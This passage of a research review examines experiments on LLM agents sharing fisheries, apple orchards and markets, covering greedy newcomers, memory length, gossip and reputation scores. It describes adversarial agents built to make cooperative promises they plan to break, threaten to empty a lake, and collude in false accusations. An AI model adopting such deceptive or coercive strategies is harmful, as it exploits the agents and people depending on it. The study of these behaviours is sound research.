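In the fishery, the newcomer never destroyed the lake. Agents caught an average of 81.0 tons each with the newcomer, compared with 71.4 tons in GPT-4o groups without one. (The paper's own comparison gives 108.8 tons for the fishery without a newcomer, but this matches its result for a different model, GPT-4-turbo.) GPT-4o agents had been fishing well below the limit, which left room for a greedier agent. If the four residents caught equal amounts and the newcomer caught the most, the equality score of 85.8 means that the newcomer took about 34% of the catch, rather than an equal share of 20%.

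All ten pasture and pollution runs with a newcomer collapsed, but so did seven of the ten without one. That difference could easily be chance. The drop in survival time in the pollution version is larger, but an average survival of 3.4 months means at least one of the five runs ended by the third month, before the newcomer could have taken anything.

The gain figures are doubtful too. To empty a stock of 100 units, agents must take at least 95, an average of 19 per agent, but the reported averages for the collapsed pasture and pollution runs are 11.5 and 12.0. These averages may cover only part of each run. If so, the overall fall from 66.0 to 34.8 overstates the damage.

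The residents' instructions also differed between the two sets of runs. In the newcomer test, the instructions described them as locals who had learned to fish from their families and cared about their village, while the agents in the ordinary runs had no such background. A cleaner test would give the residents the same instructions in both sets and add an ordinary fifth villager to one set.

### How often talk changed the newcomer's behaviour

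Piatti and colleagues quote part of a conversation in which the group confronts a newcomer called Luke, who caught 40 of the 80 tons the five took that month. John, a resident, says he is worried about the lake and asks Luke to consider changing his strategy. Luke admits he has been aggressive and suggests a meeting to agree on a sustainable plan. In another example run, the newcomer takes a large amount in month 4 and much less in later months.

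The paper presents this run as an example of a good outcome and doesn't report how often such outcomes occurred. In the fishery, a newcomer that took 40 tons every month would have left the other four agents only 10 tons a month between them. Since the lake survived in all five runs, either the newcomer cut back or the residents fished less to make room for it. Monthly catches for each agent would show which. Discussion did not save the resource in the other ten runs.

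Discussion seems to help groups without a newcomer. GPT-4o agents kept the lake's fish from running out with or without discussion, but 0.4% of their catches exceeded the sustainable limit when they could talk, compared with 31.7% when they could not.

Unlike a scripted defector, a greedy LLM agent can respond to an argument. Luke's behaviour is therefore better evidence about profit-seeking strangers than about the thieves in Ng and Shen's first phase.

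The newcomer test is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and later models behave differently in the same game. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with three runs per setup and confirmed that large models could sustain the lake. They did not repeat the newcomer test, but they mixed strong and weak models in one group, pairing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini, which fishes unsustainably on its own. They conclude that strong models can lead weaker ones to fish more carefully. Discussion may therefore also correct a member that overfishes through poor judgement, although the weak models were present from the start.

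### An overfisher from the first round

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, used GovSim to study more deliberate adversaries. They put one uncooperative agent in a group of four and gave it one of six behaviours:

- Greedy exploitation: it takes more than its share.
- Strategic deception: it makes cooperative promises that it plans to break.
- Threat: it demands a large share and says it will empty the lake if anyone objects.
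- Punishment: it cooperates until somebody breaks a limit, then takes large amounts.
- First-mover advantage: it takes a lot early, so that the others have to accept less.
- Panic buying: it overfishes because it fears that others are about to.

A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote five plans for the uncooperative agent, each listing the agent's catches and messages for all twelve rounds. It discarded plans that broke the rules, chose the highest-scoring of the rest, and revised the remaining steps after each round based on the conversation.

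The table averages the results over all six behaviours.

| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Runs lasting 12 rounds, all cooperative → one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 100% → 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 100% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 80% → 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% → 0% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 33% → 20% |
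| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% → 0% |

In experiments by Kulshreshtha and colleagues, only GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini groups stayed stable for all twelve rounds when every agent was cooperative. With an uncooperative agent, GPT-5-mini groups still survived all twelve rounds in a fifth of runs. Their summary, that cooperative groups are stable for twelve rounds and groups with an uncooperative agent collapse within one to seven, therefore does not hold for every model or run.

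The uncooperative agent was there from the first round, so the other agents had no time to build trust beforehand. These runs measure how much harm one such agent does, but not whether an established group resists it better than a new one.

Slightly more restraint from the cooperative agents might have saved some of these groups. Cooperative GPT-5-mini agents averaged 120 tons each over twelve rounds, or 10 per round. Suppose one agent takes 25 tons every round, as in a greedy plan quoted in the paper, while the other three continue to take 10. The stock falls from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30, and the lake is empty in the fourth round. If the three each cut their catch by 2 tons, to 8, the total catch is 49 tons per round and the lake stays full, even with the greedy agent still taking 25.

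In the fishery, first-mover and greedy agents destroyed the resource fastest. Deceptive agents took longer, and groups with a punishing agent lasted longest because that agent attacked only after a violation. Careful planning made the adversary more harmful. Kulshreshtha and colleagues' health score, which combines survival, gain, equality and restraint, was 51.1 when the adversary followed an unchecked first plan and 16.1 when it used the full planning process. The most developed attack also did the most harm in Ng and Shen's market.

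### Scoring a fall and a recovery

The resilience score J described earlier covers one disturbance and one measure of welfare. To build a full score from it, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues run the group with and without the disturbances and record several measures, such as the remaining stock and the equality of consumption. They calculate J for each measure and disturbance, then combine the scores, first across successive disturbances and then across measures.

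Take an invented lake that would hold 100 tons every month if nobody disturbed it. It does so for three months before a greedy newcomer arrives. The stock is then 80 and 40 tons in the next two months, followed by 60, 80, 100 and 100 as the newcomer cuts back. The fall keeps 120 of 200 ton-months, so F = 0.6, and the recovery keeps 340 of 400, so G = 0.85. The score for the stock is

J = (3 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.85 × 4) / (3 + 2 + 4) = 0.84.

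Suppose a second newcomer arrives later and does less damage, giving a J of 0.90. The rule for two successive disturbances is

combined score = (J₁ + J₂)/2 × (1 + J₂ − J₁),

with results outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearest end. Here it gives 0.87 × 1.06 = 0.92, which is higher than either score alone. If the two disturbances had come in the opposite order, the result would be 0.87 × 0.94 = 0.82, lower than either. The rule rewards a group for coping better the second time, so the final score is no longer the share of welfare that survived.

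Now suppose that equality scores only 0.50. The last step uses the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, so 0.92 and 0.50 combine to 0.65 instead of the ordinary average of 0.71. A group therefore can't make up for very unequal catches with a healthy stock.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues applied the measure to a game in which agents pick apples. Apples grow back faster on trees with more fruit left, and a tree dies when someone takes its last apple. In one test, two bots that overharvested joined a group of GPT-4 agents in round 10 and left after 5, 10 or 15 rounds. This test does introduce adversaries partway through, after the group has settled, and it includes a reference run for comparison.

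Resilience fell the longer the bots stayed. GPT-4 groups scored higher than groups of agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. After the bots left, the GPT-4 groups' apple stock began to return towards its undisturbed course, while the trained agents went on harvesting as before.

A weakness of that comparison is that it measures each group against its own undisturbed behaviour, so a group that would have stripped most of the trees anyway has less to lose from two greedy bots. It was also the experimenters who removed the bots, so the test shows that GPT-4 groups adjusted after the bots had gone, but not that the groups could have stopped them.

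### People and GPT-4 agents under the same pressure

Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) used the apple game in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* to compare groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication. They measured all four kinds of group against the same baseline so that the scores were comparable. An overharvesting bot was present throughout every episode. One, two or three shocks also removed each apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but only from trees with more than one apple.

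The groups went through these nine scenarios in order of difficulty so they could learn from each one. After each scenario, the GPT-4 agents answered twenty questions about what had happened and used the lessons in later scenarios. People communicated through ten-second voice messages, while the agents could send messages of up to fifty words at each step.

Human groups that could communicate were the most resilient, and those that couldn't did nearly as well. Both stayed stable as the shocks grew worse. GPT-4 groups that couldn't communicate deteriorated sharply in the harder scenarios. Communication improved the GPT-4 groups' scores at every level of disruption, but their scores still fell steeply when shocks were both frequent and severe. Even with communication, the GPT-4 groups never matched the human groups overall.

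GPT-4 agents tended to strip all the trees before a 250-step episode ended. The researchers therefore ran a 1,000-step test, with slower regrowth, only on people. On average, about a quarter of the apples and 60% of the trees remained. With communication, resilience was above 0.79 in all nine scenarios.

Communication helped GPT-4 agents even though they rarely used it to make agreements. Most messages from both people and agents shared information about the surroundings, and few proposed or agreed on a common strategy. Knowing where apples remained may have been enough to improve harvesting, so the result does not show that the agents negotiated a response to the bot.

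The comparison is also weak evidence about current models. Although it appeared in December 2025, it used GPT-4, a 2023 model that had to play a visual game through text descriptions. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that other LLM agents may share its limitations, but they did not test any others. The resilience formula printed in the paper also counts the length of each fall and recovery twice, so an undisturbed group would not score the intended 1. The calculations may have used the earlier, correct version of the formula.

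Unlike GovSim's fishers, the human players could attack one another. In the game's original form, a hit moves the target away from the apples. Equality fell slightly when people could communicate, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think this was because the players worked together to keep the bot away from the apples.

### Why a lake can fail where a market holds

A trader that recognises a thief can avoid further losses by refusing to deal with it, and can keep trading with honest partners. Agents that share a fishery have no comparable defence against an overfisher, even once they recognise it, because it can take fish without their consent and every ton it takes comes out of the stock they rely on.

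The residents can try to compensate by fishing less. If a newcomer takes 40 tons a month from a full lake, the four residents can keep the stock at 100 tons only by limiting themselves to 2.5 tons each. If the newcomer takes 50 tons, they have to stop fishing. At 60 tons a month, the newcomer empties the lake in the third month even if the residents catch nothing.

Retaliation also works badly in the fishery, because catching more in response to overfishing hurts the innocent members as much as the guilty one, whereas a trader can withhold goods from a cheat alone. Kulshreshtha and colleagues include one punishment plan in which an agent responds to any catch above 8 tons by taking 40 tons in every later round. The threat might deter a calculating agent, but carrying it out destroys the fish stock. The effect resembles the contagion in Kandori's model.

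A greedy newcomer also gives everyone else less reason to hold back. Suppose 40 tons of fish remain and the residents expect the newcomer to take all of it. Any fish they leave will go to the newcomer, so even a patient resident does better by catching as much as it can now. In a market, a thief doesn't reduce the value of trade between two honest agents who keep separate records of each partner, unless they come to suspect each other.

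This difference may help explain why every market in Ng and Shen's first phase kept trading with 16 thieves among 34 agents, while one overfisher among four ruined most of the groups in *The Subtle Art of Defection*. For the same reason, Ng and Shen's reported recovery within 10 to 20 rounds can't be used to predict how a commons would behave. The ordinary GovSim lake also has no equivalent of network rewiring, which lets agents cut links to bad partners.

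### When agents can vote a member out

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let GovSim agents propose laws as short computer programs, which take effect if a majority approves them. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or remove a member from the group. Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, running each one five times in every condition.

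The disruption is a shrinking lake, and no newcomer joins. Each agent needs 7 tons per round and must leave for good if its catch and savings cannot cover that. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls from 100 to 56 tons. It can then supply 28 tons per round, enough for four agents but not five.

When fish were plentiful, 75.0% of runs with lawmaking lasted to the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of runs without it, though the difference was no longer significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the share was 2.5% with lawmaking and zero without it.

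Agents often proposed removing a member but rarely agreed to it. Across all three versions, laws whose preview named the member to be removed made up 16.9% of proposals, and voters passed 1.6% of those. Rehm then changed how one removal law appeared on the ballot. It won 8% of votes when the preview named the member and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. A group might therefore find it easier to adopt a rule against overfishing before a newcomer arrives than to expel that newcomer afterwards. Rehm did not test that, and the agents facing removal had not necessarily done anything wrong. Voters might be much more willing to expel a member who had just taken half the fish in the lake.

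Exclusion by vote also differs from refusal in trade, because an agent in a market can stop dealing with a thief even if the rest of the group disagrees. Excluding an agent from a fishery takes a collective decision and a program that enforces it. Catch limits need the same, but they were easier to pass, with voters approving 35.4% of them. An enforced limit also binds a newcomer without its agreement, which a contract between two traders cannot do.

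### What carries over to trade

The survival rates from these games do not apply to trade, because they depend on a stock that one agent can destroy. The games are more relevant to the parts of a market that everyone shares. An adversary that floods a common message channel or fills a public rating system with false reports harms agents who have never dealt with it, and refusing to trade with it doesn't stop the harm. Ng and Shen's bait offers did some of this kind of harm, since they used up attention as well as goods.

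The evidence on communication is easier to apply. Traders could also confront a profit-seeking newcomer and explain what it stands to gain from honest exchange, as the fishers did with Luke. This could win them a partner that permanent exclusion would have turned away, and if the newcomer keeps stealing, they can still stop dealing with it, risking at most a few more bad trades. Testing this in a market would require both greedy newcomers that are open to persuasion and scripted defectors that are not.

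The resilience measure can be applied to trading agents with little change. An experimenter could measure the honest agents' gains per round instead of the stock of apples, and also count trades between honest agents to detect spreading suspicion. The baseline would be an identical market without adversaries.

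## Experiments on memory and reputation

A trader can refuse to deal with a thief only if it knows who the thief is. It can learn this from its own record of past rounds or from what other agents report. Researchers have run experiments on both sources, mostly in groups with fixed membership.

### Longer histories, less cooperation

Liu and colleagues found that longer histories usually reduced cooperation, even though an agent that sees more of the past should find it easier to tell reliable partners from unreliable ones. They tested seven open models in four games with nine history lengths, from 0 to 80 rounds, and ran each combination three times. Two or three copies of the same model played together for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told each agent that there was a 99% chance of another round after each one, and asked it to maximise its long-run total and to reason in writing before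 it chose.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 200 points each and mutual defection 100 each. An agent that defects alone gets 300.
- In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pool. The pool grows by half and the three share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of each point it gives.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both get that amount. If not, both get the lower claim, plus 2 for the lower claimant and minus 2 for the higher one. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
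- In the trust game, mutual cooperation pays 10 each and mutual defection 4 each, but defecting alone can pay 20.

The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices when agents saw the last 2 rounds and when they saw the last 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
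| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as harmed by longer histories. In 15 of them, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points as the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds. The other three all involve Mistral-7B, whose cooperation fell by 3 to 12 points. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated 85% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw three rounds of history and 36% when it saw five.

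Models usually cooperated even less when they saw no history, and most then cooperated less than 10% of the time in the public goods and trust games. In the combinations where longer histories reduced cooperation, it usually peaked at five visible rounds or fewer.

Payoffs fell less than cooperation did. Gemma's cooperation in the trust game fell by four fifths, but its average payoff fell from 8.6 to 5.2 points per round, because an agent still gets 4 points when both defect.

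### Where long histories did no harm

In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed near or above 95% for most history lengths. Every model showed the decline in at least one of the four games. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost perfectly in three games but only 7% of the time in the trust game with 80 rounds visible. GPT-OSS-120B never defected in the prisoner's dilemma once it could see a past round, yet it contributed only 4% of the time in the public goods game with the longest history. A model's cooperation in one game is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a market with different payoffs.

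Liu and colleagues call these ten combinations "memory immune", but the term may be too strong. In seven of them, agents cooperated at least 99.8% of the time at every history length from 1 to 80. The agents' records therefore contained almost no defections, so seeing a longer history gave them no reason for suspicion. These runs show that cooperation can last for hundreds of rounds when nothing disturbs it, but they don't show how a theft would affect it.

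The public goods game with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is better evidence of tolerance, because the agents free-rode in about 1% to 3% of their choices and the group still recovered every time. Liu and colleagues also report that some cooperative models mention defection in up to about 90% of their written reasoning, and conclude that these models override what they see in the record. But a model may mention defection just because it is weighing its options.

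### What is in the record matters more than its length

A longer history makes the prompt longer and adds old betrayals to it. The experiment with invented records, mentioned at the start of the report, separates these two effects. In the trust game, the program always showed 80 rounds, but it kept only the most recent real ones and replaced the rest with invented rounds of mutual cooperation.

| Model | 2 rounds shown, both real | 80 shown, all real | 80 shown, last 40 real | 80 shown, last 10 real | 80 shown, last 2 real |
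|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 11% | 46% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 13% | 26% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 32% | 66% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 12% | 71% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 29% | 33% | 45% |

Cooperation changed a great deal although the number of visible rounds stayed the same, so the length of the visible history alone can't explain the decline. Agents in both the first and last columns saw only two real rounds, but the 78 invented rounds raised cooperation in all five models. A good record therefore raises cooperation more than forgetting a bad one does. A group that has traded honestly for a long time may have some protection when a few strangers start to steal.

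That protection would probably be weaker in a real market, where the record would keep each betrayal for as long as the history length allowed. The experiment instead hid each betrayal after 2, 10 or 40 rounds and showed an invented good round in its place.

A second version, in the traveler's dilemma, included defections in the invented rounds. Each invented round showed either two claims of 5 or two claims of 2, in proportions based on real play. With two real rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after an all-cooperative record and 3% after a mixed one. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 52% and 29%.

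Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B stayed at about 100% cooperation with either record. But if the proportions in the mixed records came from each model's own play, these two models' records contained hardly any defections. Liu and colleagues did not test the closest equivalent of an injection in this kind of game, which would be to insert a fixed number of defections into the record of a group that had been cooperating.

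### When one agent remembers more than another

Honest agents in a real market may remember different numbers of past rounds, because different developers build them. Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw 2 rounds of history with a copy of the same model that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated more in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, it cooperated 32% of the time and its partner 4%. Part of this gap may come from the game itself, because the two roles have different payoffs and the second player always had the longer memory. Repeating the experiment with the roles swapped would show whether it does.

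The results were less uniform in the three-player public goods game. When one of three GPT-OSS-20B agents had a long memory, cooperation in the group fell from 47% to 28%, and with two such agents it fell to 16%. Mistral-7B showed a similar but smaller decline. Llama-4-Scout-17B, however, cooperated slightly more in mixed groups (89% and 90%) than in groups where every agent had a short memory (83%). Liu and colleagues describe distrust spreading from even a single agent with a long memory, but this pattern is clear in only two of the five models.

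For those two models, a newcomer could lower cooperation without any hostile intent, simply because its developer gave it a longer history.

### The role of written reasoning

In another test, the prompt told agents to give only their choice, with no written reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, the same in 7 and lower in 4. The largest change was for Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game, where cooperation rose from 7% to 100%.

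Liu and colleagues emphasise the game in which each model changed most, so their main figures overstate the usual effect. Gemma contributed 53% of the time in the public goods game with written reasoning and never without it. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 97% to 25% even without written reasoning. Removing written reasoning helps in many cases but doesn't reliably prevent the decline in cooperation.

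In a search of 378,000 passages of the agents' written reasoning, words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer with longer histories, while words such as "betray" and "risk" remained about as common. GPT-OSS-20B used 36 cooperative words per thousand with 2 rounds visible and 15 with 80. The main change seems to be that agents think less about what they would gain by cooperating, rather than that they become more alarmed. But word counts can't show whether the wording caused the choices.

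Liu and colleagues therefore trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 passages of reasoning about long-term gains, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of the training.

The passages were not selected by their final choice, but 98% of those with this style of reasoning ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate whatever its partner does. If so, it would be easy to exploit, because it would keep delivering to a partner it had already identified as a thief. A few runs against a scripted defector would show whether the training made the agents more patient or just more exploitable.

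### What this suggests about an injection

*The Memory Curse* includes no hostile agents or newcomers, so we can only infer what its results imply for an injection of adversaries. An adversary's defections remain in the record after it leaves. Suppose four thieves each rob an honest agent once in round 51 and then disappear. An agent that sees the last 5 rounds sees these thefts until round 56, while one that sees the last 80 sees them until round 131. An agent that treats its record as evidence of how others generally behave may trade less with honest partners for as long as the thefts remain visible.

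A market could limit this damage by keeping a separate record for each partner. In Liu and colleagues' games, every past defection came from an agent still in the game, so it was evidence about a current partner. In Ng and Shen's market, a theft appears only under the thief's name.

Thefts would also make up a small part of the record. An agent that makes eight trades per round has made 640 after 80 rounds, and four thefts are 0.6% of those. By contrast, the agents in Liu and colleagues' work that cooperated less than 10% of the time saw histories that were mostly defections.

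The separation is incomplete because all the records end up in the same prompt. In Chen's experiment, the two Claude models checked reliable teammates more often after another teammate had failed, an example of suspicion spreading from one partner to another.

However, a shorter history could let a thief rob the same agent more often. If the thief steals again as soon as its last theft is no longer visible, it could steal every six rounds when the agent sees five rounds of history, or nine times between rounds 51 and 100, but only once in that period when the agent sees eighty. A lifetime tally for each partner, with details of only the last few rounds, would let an agent remember the thief without filling its prompt with old betrayals. Ng and Shen's agents have this kind of memory, which may help explain why their market kept working with communication alone.

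### Reputation and the power to cut links

An agent that relies only on its own memory can't recognize a thief it has never met. In RepuNet, the system from which Ng and Shen took network rewiring, agents also learn from one another. Ren and colleagues tested it with twenty GPT-4o mini agents. The prompts described ten of them as rational and self-interested and the other ten as altruistic.

After two agents meet, each writes a short assessment of the other and of itself, with a score between −1 and 1. Each then decides whether to gossip about the other, and to whom. The listener judges how credible the gossip is, based on the gossiper's reputation and on how much past gossip the listener has found unreliable, and then updates its own assessment. Agents also decide whether to form, keep or cut a link to a partner, which affects whom they meet later. The language model makes all these judgements,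 and no formula combines them.

Ren and colleagues ran three games five times each. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. In the second, agents chose whether to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for them but good for the community. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, the amount doubled, and the trustee either divided it as promised or kept more for itself. The table gives the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds.

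| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points, while removing reputation lowered it by 47 to 72. In the prisoner's dilemma, two other models also cooperated much more with the full system than without it, at 95% compared with 10% for Qwen3 Plus and 95% compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

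Half of the agents were supposed to be self-interested. If all twenty acted equally often, a rate of 93% means that the self-interested ones cooperated at least 86% of the time. RepuNet therefore changed their behavior, in addition to keeping them away from the altruistic agents. A scripted defector would not change its behavior, so only the ability to avoid partners would help against it.

Ren and colleagues never removed link-cutting by itself, so their experiment doesn't show how much it contributes. In Ng and Shen's market, agents earned more with scores and link-cutting than with scores only, but each result came from a single run.

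Some of RepuNet's effect may also come from its prompts, which ask agents to rate themselves on trustworthiness and willingness to help. Rating itself after every exchange might make a self-interested agent more cooperative even if it knew nothing about its partners. To test this, a control group could write the same self-assessments without receiving any information about the other agents.

In RepuNet, an agent has no score for a stranger until it meets the stranger or hears gossip about it. Even if the gossip is good, the agent can't link to the stranger until they have met. All twenty agents started as strangers, so none joined an established network. If an honest agent did join one, the existing members might already prefer one another, and the newcomer would then need chance meetings to earn its first links.

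The gossip might also be slow to expose an adversary. In the energy game, about 90% of gossip was positive, and agents with better reputations attracted more of it. Such a network spreads praise for reliable members faster than warnings about thieves. Removing gossip from the same game barely reduced cooperation, but no agent in it set out to defect every time.

### Gossip among agents that never meet again

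In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested gossip in a setting where it matters much more. In their main game, agents meet in random pairs, and one, the donor, can pay a cost to give the other, the recipient, a larger benefit. The reported payoffs fit a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5. The two then switch roles and move on to new partners. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never repay the donor, and a self-interested agent has a reason to give only if others will hear about it.

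After each decision, the recipient sends a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Agents base their decisions on these messages and their own experience, with no numerical score. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium if agents value a payoff in the next round at least 1/5 as much as the same payoff now, where 1/5 is the ratio of cost to benefit in this game. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, as in the theorem of Tewolde and colleagues.

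Six of the eight models never gave anything without gossip, but all eight cooperated when they had it, at rates from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. Each agent made only four donation decisions per run, so these rates show how cooperation starts but are little evidence of how it lasts.

The models also cooperated for different reasons. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the value of the next round's payoffs to 0.1, below the 1/5 threshold, DeepSeek in reasoning mode and OpenAI's o4-mini almost stopped giving, but GPT-4o mini still gave every time. DeepSeek and o4-mini seem to have cooperated because it raised their payoffs, while GPT-4o mini did so even when it didn't. An agent like GPT-4o mini is a reliable partner but may be easier to exploit.

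Cooperation fell sharply when agents could gossip only by sending a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning. Even when the prompt explained that 1 was good and 0 was bad, several models did worse than with full messages. Unlike a single digit, free text can carry a judgement about how agents ought to behave.

Reasoning models mostly criticised defection, while chat models mostly described it neutrally. The mild gossip in RepuNet, which ran on the chat model GPT-4o mini, fits this pattern. A group's ability to warn its members about a thief may therefore depend on which model its members use.

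### Hostile agents in a gossip network

Zhu and colleagues included hostile agents. One test added a greedy agent that always defected and never sent messages. The other agents gave to it less often after it had taken part in more interactions and criticism of it had accumulated. Helping it also did nothing for a donor's reputation, because it never praised those who gave to it.

Another test added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two colluders. Only the donor and the recipient see what happened in an exchange, so other agents can't directly check an accusation. But an agent that has received help from the accused has reason to doubt the accuser's later messages. This defence would weaken if colluders made up a large part of the group, because it needs enough honest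 witnesses.

Zhu and colleagues call these adversaries "malicious entrants", but they don't give the round of entry in their main account of the tests. The tests show that gossip can contain hostile agents in a group, but without a period of undisturbed cooperation for comparison, they don't show how much adversaries who joined partway would reduce cooperation or how quickly it would recover.

The log has no messages about a stranger. In the example strategy in Zhu and colleagues' theory, agents help anyone who has never defected, so a stranger starts in good standing. DeepSeek in reasoning mode must have treated strangers similarly, because it gave in every round, including the first, when nobody had a record. A thief that joined such a group could collect donations until its first turn as a donor, when refusing to give would expose it.

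Ev-Trust, the system by Wang and colleagues, averages the opinions of an agent's trusted neighbours. If none of those neighbours has dealt with a newcomer, the newcomer's standing depends on the default the designer chose.

### Where a stranger's score should start

Ng and Shen's reputation rule shows the effect of the default. After each trade, the rule multiplies the agent's old score by 0.9 and adds 0.1 if the agent delivered. A thief that starts at 1.0 drops to 0.90 after its first theft, the same score as an honest agent that delivered in all of its many trades except the last.

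Suppose agents trade normally only with partners whose score is at least 0.5. The table compares three starting values.

| Starting score | Thief's score after 5 thefts | Thefts until the score is below 0.5 | Deliveries an honest newcomer needs to reach 0.5 | Deliveries it needs to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.59 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | already below | 5 | 20 |

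A thief that starts with a score of 1.0 can steal seven times before it is stopped. Ng and Shen's honest agents made up to seven trades per round in their busiest market, so a thief trading at that pace could commit all seven thefts in one round. If newcomers start at 0.5 instead, a thief is stopped after one theft, and an honest newcomer can still trade at once. The honest newcomer would be at a disadvantage only if others preferred partners with higher scores, and at the same pace it would need about three rounds to reach 0.9.

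Starting newcomers at 0.2 keeps thieves out altogether but makes honest newcomers trade at a loss at first. Suppose established agents accept deliveries from a newcomer below 0.5 but send nothing back. In the simple exchange, the newcomer loses 5 over five such deliveries, when five normal trades would have earned it 10. It recovers that loss in its next three normal trades, so a newcomer that plans to stay can bear the delay. But one that needs only one or two trades would do better not to enter.

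The best starting score depends on whether thieves can change their names. If names are fixed, 0.5 works well, because four thieves can steal only four times in total if everyone sees the scores immediately. If new names are free, each thief can steal once, return at 0.5 and steal again. With a starting score of 0.2, a thief has to spend 5 on free deliveries to reach 0.53, and one theft then earns it 3 and lowers its score to 0.47. It therefore loses 2 each time it returns under a new name to steal once more. Honest newcomers have to make the same free deliveries, a cost that Friedman and Resnick found unavoidable when names are free. Thieves returning under new names is a real risk, since most of the sellers in the market of Lei and colleagues said they intended to return under a new identity.

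Designers could avoid part of this trade-off by showing how many trades a score is based on, as Ng and Shen do. A score of 1.0 after 200 deliveries is much stronger evidence than the same score after none. Agents could then limit a first trade to a single unit and increase the amount as the count grows, so an honest newcomer could start trading immediately while a thief could take very little.

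## Experiments on contracts, mediators and regulators

Even with a well-chosen starting score, the first agent to deal with a thief can lose goods. In theory, a contract, a mediator or a regulator can protect that agent too. The experiments in this section mostly test these protections in groups whose members all start together.

### Four mechanisms tested on the same models

CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, varies only the mechanism, keeping the models and games fixed. The six models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They play the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game, with payoffs much like those in *The Memory Curse*. Each model is instructed to maximise its own points. In the runs without reputation, every combination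 of models plays each game three times.

Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player gets a new partner every round. The basic version shows what that partner did in its recent exchanges. The extended version also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done, what their partners had done, and so on.

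Mediation and contracts begin with a design stage. For mediation, each player proposes a rule for how the mediator will act for the players who delegate to it, depending on how many do. Players approve as many proposals as they like, and the one with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random. Each player then delegates or chooses its own action. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule has the mediator cooperate only if both players delegate.

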